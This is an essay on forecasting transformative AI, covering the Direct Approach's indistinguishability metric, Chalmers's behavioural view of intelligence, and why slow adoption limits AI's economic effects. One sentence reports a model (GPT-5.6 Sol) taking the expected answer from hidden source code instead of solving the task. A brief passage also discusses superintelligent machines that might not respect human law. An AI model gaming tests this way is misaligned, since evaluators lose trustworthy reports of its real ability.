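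A higher slowdown factor makes the forecast earlier, because a model needs less computation to fool a worse judge. But fooling a worse judge is also weaker evidence of competence. At 10,000 tokens and a slowdown factor of 10, an ideal judge could still identify the machine from its text at odds of about ten billion to one. Suppose that at a crucial step in a proof, a scientist would write the correct symbol 99% of the time and the model only 1%. If its text were otherwise perfect, the model could make about five such mistakes in one paper and still reach the threshold. With a slowdown factor of 53, it could make about 27.

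Whether this matters depends on what the judge overlooks. An ideal judge could identify a machine by very slight differences in how often it uses commas or the word "thus", but a human judge who misses those differences can assess the science just as well. If the human also misses invalid proofs, a model could be indistinguishable from humans to that judge and still be bad at science. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, which should help the judge catch them. But such a judge would probably also have a low slowdown factor, which would raise the estimate of the computation needed.

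The forecaster Nuño Sempere objects to the slowdown factor for a different reason. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, he points out that judges who were merely slow could notice this and correct for it by updating faster. He suspects that people also take some evidence for a human as evidence for a machine, or the reverse. In the San Diego Turing Test experiments, interrogators picked the real human over GPT-4.5 with its persona in only 27% of games. This supports him, because a slow judge who always updated in the right direction would do better than chance.

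Sempere also worries about models that are nearly perfect but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like an image generator that draws a strange hand. The formula assumes that evidence builds up gradually until it just reaches the limit. With such models, the judge may learn almost nothing from most of the text and then become certain at once. The average number of tokens would then be a poor guide to whether the judge could recognise any particular paper.

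He was still fairly positive about the method, which he called elegant. He recommended describing its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, because the result holds only if the scaling laws continue and the other assumptions don't introduce too much error.

### Does the scaling law describe the right thing?

The calculation requires *L*∞ to equal the true entropy of human writing. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that *L*∞ is only the lowest loss that one kind of model, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach as it grew. Barnett replied that the two should be equal if the models can represent a wide enough range of patterns. He admitted that real models probably fall short, partly because they can process only a limited amount of text at once.

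The objection is more serious than he suggests in his reply. If the best loss that such models can approach is 0.05 above the true entropy, a judge ten times slower than the ideal would recognise any of them within about 460 tokens, however much computation went into training. The models would therefore never produce a convincing paper, and the method would give no upper bound for them.

Researchers also don't know *L*∞ precisely enough. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 study of the method by the research group Convergence Analysis, describes Epoch's attempt to replicate DeepMind's scaling law. Epoch recovered the data from a graph in DeepMind's paper and found that DeepMind's formula fitted them badly. Epoch's own fit raised *L*∞ from 1.69 to 1.82. That change of 0.13 is more than fifty times the excess loss of 0.0023 allowed in the 10,000-token example. With all of Epoch's new constants,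 the example requires about 10^34 operations instead of 6 × 10^36.

The reader who questioned *L*∞ also pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, and asked why a model's loss should be evidence of anything about human-level reasoning. The objection fails because, as Barnett answered, the method is based on whether a person could tell the model's writing from human writing. That is a different skill from predicting the next token, and the method doesn't compare the model's predictions with a person's.

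The kind of text matters too. DeepMind's law describes models trained on internet text, and *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that standard scaling laws apply only to the kind of data used in training. A model might lower its average loss by getting better at recipes and football reports without improving at science. Barnett agreed that he lacked data on scientific text, and said he cared more about the method than about its early results.

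Important papers also contain something new. A model that learns to imitate existing papers might write plausible ones that merely repeat what scientists already know. Barnett replied that models like GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, so learning from human text doesn't restrict a model to repeating it. That is true, but a poem doesn't have to agree with experimental results. A commenter proposed a better test, in which a model gets only the information Newton had and has to find equivalent laws of motion.

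The length of a paper may also be a poor guide to how long a model has to reason coherently, since a physicist may spend years on an equation that takes up one line. Most sciences also require experiments, so indistinguishable papers would be good evidence of scientific ability only if the judge could check that the experiments had happened and repeat them. Barnett accepted that a model could reason as well as a scientist and still have little immediate effect on the economy, and he called his own assumption that economic transformation would soon follow "questionable".

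### From operations to years

Epoch AI turned the computation into a date by combining it with estimates of how fast spending on training would grow and how fast computer hardware and algorithms would improve. Because the method gives an upper bound, it then moved every estimate of the computation two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 operations, measured in orders of magnitude, so 6 × 10^36 becomes about 3 × 10^33. Some downward adjustment is sensible if the aim is a best guess, but Epoch AI doesn't derive the size of this one from any measurement.

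The forecast on Epoch AI's page gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. Other versions of the model had medians of 2033 and 2036. Epoch AI revised its guesses about investment and algorithmic progress between versions. It says the model's output is not its overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

Convergence Analysis changed the inputs one at a time, starting from the version with a median of 2033:

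| Change | New median |
|---|---|
| Slowdown factor between 5 and 100, instead of 6.6 and 433 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| Ten times as much text needed | 2057 |

Liu's estimate of the slowdown factor, 5 to 14, falls between the two ranges in the table. Using it would probably move the median to somewhere between 2039 and 2076. A few experiments with human judges could therefore change the forecast by decades.

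Forecasters may also disagree with the model's output when it is based on their own estimates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* took some of its inputs from participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but superforecasters gave 3.75% when the institute asked them directly. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The participants may not have seen what their estimates implied, or they may have doubted that enough computation would produce transformative AI. In either case, users of the model can't claim that its output represents the participants' views.

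### Ability without better imitation

Barnett warned from the start that the bound might be far above the real requirement, which would make it fairly useless for predicting dates. Since then, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which makes this more likely. They let a model attempt a task, such as fixing a program, check automatically whether it succeeded, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more common. The score doesn't depend on whether a person would have written the same thing.

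A model trained this way can become much better at programming while its loss on human text stays the same or gets worse. Even if it writes better programs than any person, its k-performance may be low because a judge can recognise its style immediately. By the Direct Approach's measure, such a model has made no progress towards the threshold, although it may be close to doing the work the threshold was supposed to represent. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score on Hume's two-hour test, which did not require its code to look human.

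Epoch AI's forecast allows for better algorithms, using a rate of progress estimated from computer vision, where researchers measured how much less computation a model needed to reach the same performance. Even if reinforcement learning counts as a better algorithm, that rate doesn't show how much a language model can gain from practising tasks with automatic checks. The downward adjustment for the upper bound allows for such methods only by guesswork.

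None of this refutes the upper bound. Even if a model trained with 10^28 operations transformed the economy, 10^34 operations would still be enough. A model would count against the premise if expert judges with good tools could not tell its whole papers from those of scientists, but it turned out to be bad at science.

A forecaster who cares about ability can also measure it directly. In a paper from Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted models' benchmark scores from the size of their training budgets. This worked better than first predicting an intermediate measure, such as the loss, and using that to predict the scores, because errors in the two steps can compound. Their method still needs benchmarks that measure the right abilities, but the forecaster doesn't have to decide how much text a human judge would need.

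The Direct Approach is more useful for answering someone who thinks language models could never do scientific research, however large they became. If the scaling law holds and the judge is good enough, some finite amount of computation would let them at least write papers as good as a scientist's. A sceptic would have to say which assumption fails, and could reasonably point to the uncertainty about *L*∞.

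## Can a forecast of transformative AI avoid claims about machine cognition?

Barnett and Besiroglu tried to forecast when a model could write research papers as good as a scientist's, and they didn't have to say whether it would understand what it wrote. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended setting that question aside thirteen years earlier, in a paper about machines far more intelligent than people. If his argument works, forecasters don't need to settle the dispute about machine minds.

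### Measuring intelligence by behaviour alone

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines an argument from 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a more capable successor, which could design a better one still. Chalmers concludes that, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any person within decades of that, and within further decades a superintelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

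One of Chalmers's main reasons for expecting human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, and engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Searle and Block would object that the simulation might have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he doesn't want his conclusion to depend on that. For this argument, he therefore defines intelligence only in terms of behaviour and behavioural dispositions, and behaviour as the physical outputs a system produces. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world, he says, "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

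He makes this move in a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine affects the rest of the world only through its outputs.
2. Two machines that would produce the same outputs in every situation would therefore have the same effects, whatever went on inside them.
3. At some point there will be machines whose outputs match those of a superintelligence.
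4. Outputs of that quality would transform the world.
5. So machines will transform the world, whether or not they are conscious or truly intelligent.

The second step has a small exception, because people may react to what they know about a machine's inner workings. A government might ban a machine that copied a human brain but allow one that produced identical outputs in a different way. But the government's beliefs about the machines would cause the different treatment, and those beliefs would have the same effect if they were false.

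Chalmers, who is not a behaviourist, uses "intelligence" in a special sense for one argument and makes no claim about what intelligence really is. Block could accept this usage and still deny that his lookup table thinks. If the table could exist, and its recorded replies included a cure for cancer, the cure would work whether or not the table thinks.

Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". The argument needs a capacity *G*, which might be programming ability, that makes a system better at creating systems with more *G*. It also needs a capacity *H* that people care about, such as the ability to do science, and that improves when *G* improves enough. A critic who thinks that no single quality deserves the name "intelligence" therefore has to dispute something more specific, such as whether better programmers can build systems that are better at science.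 Chalmers says such links are far from trivial.

### What his critics disputed

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. Three sceptical commentators thought AI would leave out something crucial to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed having a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture.

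Chalmers replies that the argument still holds if people equate intelligence with understanding. Simulating a brain would give a machine human-level understanding, and better methods would then take machines beyond that level. If bodies and culture matter, engineers can give the machine a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems.

This reply reopens the dispute that the stipulation avoided, because anyone who agrees with Searle will deny that a simulated brain understands anything. The stipulation suggests a better answer, which is that a forecaster can consider outputs alone, whether or not producing them requires understanding. If it doesn't, a lack of understanding won't reduce the machines' effects. If it does, the outputs won't appear until machines understand. Greenfield's view could still be a reason to forecast a later date, if she is right that the work requires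 understanding and that machines are a long way from having it.

Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure will at least capture something people care about. That is enough for a forecast of effects on human life, though not for a theory of intelligence in general.

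### Consciousness, goals and organisation

A forecaster might need a claim about what goes on inside a machine to state a forecast, to give evidence for it, or to predict what the machines will do once they exist.

| Claim about the machine | Does stating the forecast require it? | Does supporting the forecast require it? | Does predicting the machine's behaviour require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is conscious or genuinely understands | No | Not unless the work itself requires it | No, if we know its dispositions |
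| It has particular goals | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes, wherever it has a choice |
| Its organisation lets an ability carry over to new tasks | No | Yes | Yes, for tasks nobody has tested |

Claims about consciousness are the easiest for a forecast to leave out. Neither Karnofsky's definitions of transformative AI nor the thresholds in the expert surveys list consciousness as a requirement. Two machines with the same behavioural dispositions will by definition do the same things, even if only one of them is conscious.

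The one view of consciousness that a forecaster can't ignore is that the mind is not physical but still influences what people do, and that no machine could reproduce that influence. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance to his argument. His stipulation doesn't answer it, because the view implies that machines will never produce some of the outputs. He thinks there is little evidence for the view, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled. A forecaster can treat it as one more source of doubt. If she would otherwise give transformative AI a 60% chance, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a barrier exists, she should lower her forecast to 54%.

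Goals are harder to leave out of a forecast. Chalmers concludes only that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", by which he means anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a lack of interest, whether people chose not to build better machines or the machines chose not to build their successors. Anyone who turns his conditional conclusion into a date therefore needs a view about motives. People's motives are enough if the machines only do what people ask, but if the machines choose their own projects, a forecaster needs to know something about what they tend to choose.

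Goals matter even more to how a transformation would turn out. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in his commentary that people could deal with conflicts with machines as they deal with conflicts between generations, where older people use legal contracts to pay younger ones for a degree of loyalty. Chalmers doubts that people would have enough to offer such powerful machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law. He thinks both would depend on the machines' values and motives.

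"Goal" can be used here in a weak sense, similar to Dennett's intentional stance. In this sense, a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards the same result when circumstances change. When GPT-5.6 Sol took the expected answer from hidden source code instead of solving the problem, METR learned something about what the model steers towards without having to decide whether it wanted anything. So a forecaster can treat goals as dispositions too. But the most important situations may be ones nobody has observed, in which a system has far more freedom than any test has given it.

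### From past scores to future work

Abilities raise the same difficulty, which is the best reason to doubt that forecasts can avoid claims about cognition. Chalmers's argument is about dispositions, which include what a machine would do in untested situations, but a forecaster has only test scores. Systems with very different dispositions can get the same score, as A and B did on the physics test. Someone who expects a new system to do as well at the engineering firm as it did on the test is assuming that it produced its answers in roughly the same way as A.

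Testers can check this with fresh tasks, without looking inside the machine. Suppose the firm picks 300 problems at random from its current work, none of which the system has seen, and the system solves them all. A system that failed on 1% of such problems would have only about a 5% chance of solving all 300, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The firm can therefore be fairly confident that the system's failure rate on its current work is below 1%.

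Dhar and colleagues defend a general version of this reply and want evaluators to measure generality instead of intelligence. They offer a proof that the guarantee about unseen tasks tightens roughly with the square root of the number of tasks tested. By that rule, testing on 100 tasks would give a guarantee about ten times as tight as testing on one.

However, the guarantee covers only new tasks that come from the same distribution as the tested ones. In the paper's own illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares only for handball and badminton, and that robot fails at polo. The engineer who aims for generality succeeds, but only after including polo in the preparation from the start, which would be impossible for a sport that hasn't been invented yet.

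Forecasters of transformative AI often can't test the systems or sample the work that their forecasts are about. A firm can sample the work it has today but not the work it will have in 2040, some of which will exist only because AI has changed the economy. For example, somebody may have to check the design of a kind of power station that doesn't exist yet. The machines that would do this work don't exist yet either. A forecaster who extends the trend in time horizons is therefore extrapolating both from today's tasks to future tasks and from today's models to their successors.

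So a forecast needs some claim about organisation, but the claim can be modest. The forecaster has to assume that whatever produces success on the tested tasks will also work on the later ones, or that developers will find something that does, but she doesn't have to say what it is. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody knew how it worked. From experience, they could predict its effects well in patients like those they had already treated, but less well in children with viral infections, in whom doctors later linked the drug to a rare and dangerous illness.

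Earlier predictions provide some evidence about how well models' abilities carry over to new tasks. Researchers can check whether models' scores from one year predicted results on tasks invented the next year. Models' improvement on ARC-AGI-3, whose games were unlike earlier tests, is encouraging for someone who expects abilities to carry over. METR's finding that models did well on long software tasks but poorly on tasks requiring judgement is less encouraging. Using this record still means assuming that the future will resemble the past, but forecasters of the weather and house prices assume that too, without making any claim about minds.

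Evidence about a model's mechanisms can also make the assumption safer or riskier, so there is a reason to study those mechanisms even for someone who doesn't care whether models understand anything.

The forecast date can also depend on how well AI systems transfer abilities from one task to another. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if systems got better at applying what they learn in areas where data is easy to collect to other areas. Suppose a system needs six months of practice in each of 100 trades, and developers can arrange ten trades at a time. Covering all the trades would take five years, or six months if practice in the first ten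 were enough for the rest. Narayanan and Cotra disagree about how machines learn, but neither has to say anything about consciousness.

### Why adoption may set the pace

Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would not be enough to predict when AI will change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it had exploded and had an immediate effect on the war. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect, because firms first have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to adapt the law. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy.

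They sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its internals or its behaviour in controlled tests. They set aside definitions based on internals because they care about effects. They think OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, describes "a property of the state of the world" more than a property of an AI system. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't fully replace a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients.

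Like Chalmers, Narayanan and Kapoor leave consciousness and understanding out of their forecast, but they expect much slower change than Good's argument suggests. Their disagreement with people who expect sudden change is mostly about how firms, governments and researchers work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Power depends on what people allow the system to do. If people check everything a system does, its goals make less difference, so a forecaster needs to know less about them. But this relies on a prediction that people will keep checking, which Narayanan and Kapoor make partly because they expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so.

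Slow adoption wouldn't stop AI from being transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3%, and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. An economy that grows 2.5% a year becomes almost twelve times as large in a century. Their argument is therefore a better reason to expect a gradual transformation than no transformation.

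*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls capability thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. It also says that its forecast of slow change would hold even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. One of its examples of institutions delaying technology is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone. It holds that capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were strikingly accurate about the technology, but he later conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction. His record fits the paper's view, though one person's record is weak evidence.

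Low adoption limits AI's effect on productivity. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan cites figures suggesting that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. If a better model had saved half the time, with the same hours of use, the gain would still have been less than 2 percentage points. These figures come from an early stage of adoption, but later gains can also be estimated by multiplying the share of working hours in which people use AI by the share of time it saves in those hours.

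### Writing more code and releasing a little more software

Software is a good place to look for this gap because models are good at programming and firms have adopted them quickly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with data from Microsoft about when developers started using AI tools. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately.

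The tools came in three generations. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types, and it raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding the second, agents that write code alongside the developer, brought the increase to 140%. Adding the third, agents that work alone on a task until it is finished, brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller at later stages of the work.

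| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Amount with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Requests to add changes to a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of software | 1.3 times |

They explain the pattern by supposing that each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing reviewers. To see what this implies, suppose that there are only two stages and that they count equally. Finished output is then:

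*Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort at the later stage. Both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and nothing else changes, *Y* rises to about 1.24. Even with unlimited code, *Y* would rise to only about 1.26, though doubling *H* would double that limit to 2.52. The equal weights are invented and the model in the study has more stages, so the closeness of 1.26 to the measured 1.3 is not confirmation. But the calculation shows why an AI that writes code ten times as fast may make little difference while people still check all of it.

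More releases don't necessarily mean more use, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025 on four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and we can't tell which from the data.

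The study has other limits. It was not a randomised experiment, although the same analysis of coding tools without AI served as a check. It measures quality only indirectly, so it could miss an improvement if developers put more into each release. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### Facts about firms

Two firms might use the same model. One has a senior engineer approve every change and releases software four times a year. The other checks changes with automated tests and releases every day. The model will probably raise releases much more at the second firm. Nothing about the model's mind could explain the difference, since the model is the same. To predict the difference, a forecaster needs to know how many reviewers each firm has, who is liable when something breaks, and whether customers want more releases.

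*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software development as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI has greatly reduced the work of executing, but people still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it, which requires a deep understanding of the system. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone won't remove these parts of the job, because people who can delegate one kind of decision move on to harder ones, and society can insist on keeping people accountable.

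They use the GitHub study as evidence, but they compare an eightfold increase in lines of code with a 30% increase in releases, and those figures are for different sets of tools. The agents that work alongside developers raised lines of code eightfold and releases by only 20%. All the tools together raised lines of code more than seventeenfold and releases by 30%. The mismatch makes the gap between code and releases look smaller than either correct comparison does.

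They also give evidence about jobs. In March 2025, New York added a box to its mass-layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company had, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI affects hiring more than firing. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists in which employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

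This is good evidence that crossing a threshold in programming did not cause mass layoffs by the middle of 2026, but much weaker evidence for the "won't" in their title. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to depend partly on whether future tools write code that needs less review, or take over more of the later stages. In the two-stage calculation, further improvements in writing code hardly matter, but an AI that could also review the code would lift the limit. Effects could therefore stay small for a long time and then grow quickly, even if each model was only slightly better than the last.

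Whether AI takes over code review depends on the firm as well as the model, because the firm has to trust the model, and an insurer or a court may have to agree. They would want to know how often the model misses errors, including kinds nobody thought to test for. The assumption that abilities carry over to new cases therefore matters for adoption too. If they already knew the model's error rate in the cases they cared about, a claim that it truly understands the code would add little.

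### What the forecaster has to state

Helen Toner (2026), who works on AI policy, suggests that people who expect a sudden change should stop saying "AGI", name the specific milestone they think would cause it, and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research and AI as adaptable as humans. A tester could treat adaptability, which sounds like a property of a machine's mind, as a disposition to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, and measure it on newly invented tasks.

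A forecaster could estimate the chance of one route to transformative AI by multiplying three probabilities. She might give a 60% chance that by 2035 AI systems will match skilled professionals on tests covering most paid work. If they do, she might give a 70% chance that the ability carries over to work that nobody could have tested in advance. If that happens too, she might give a 50% chance that by 2045 firms and governments will let the systems do enough of this work to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The product is 21%. Readers can dispute each estimate separately. Cotra might raise the 70%, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably lower the 50%. Learning that the systems were conscious would not by itself give the forecaster a reason to change the first two estimates, but she might lower the third if she expected voters to object to putting conscious machines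 to work.
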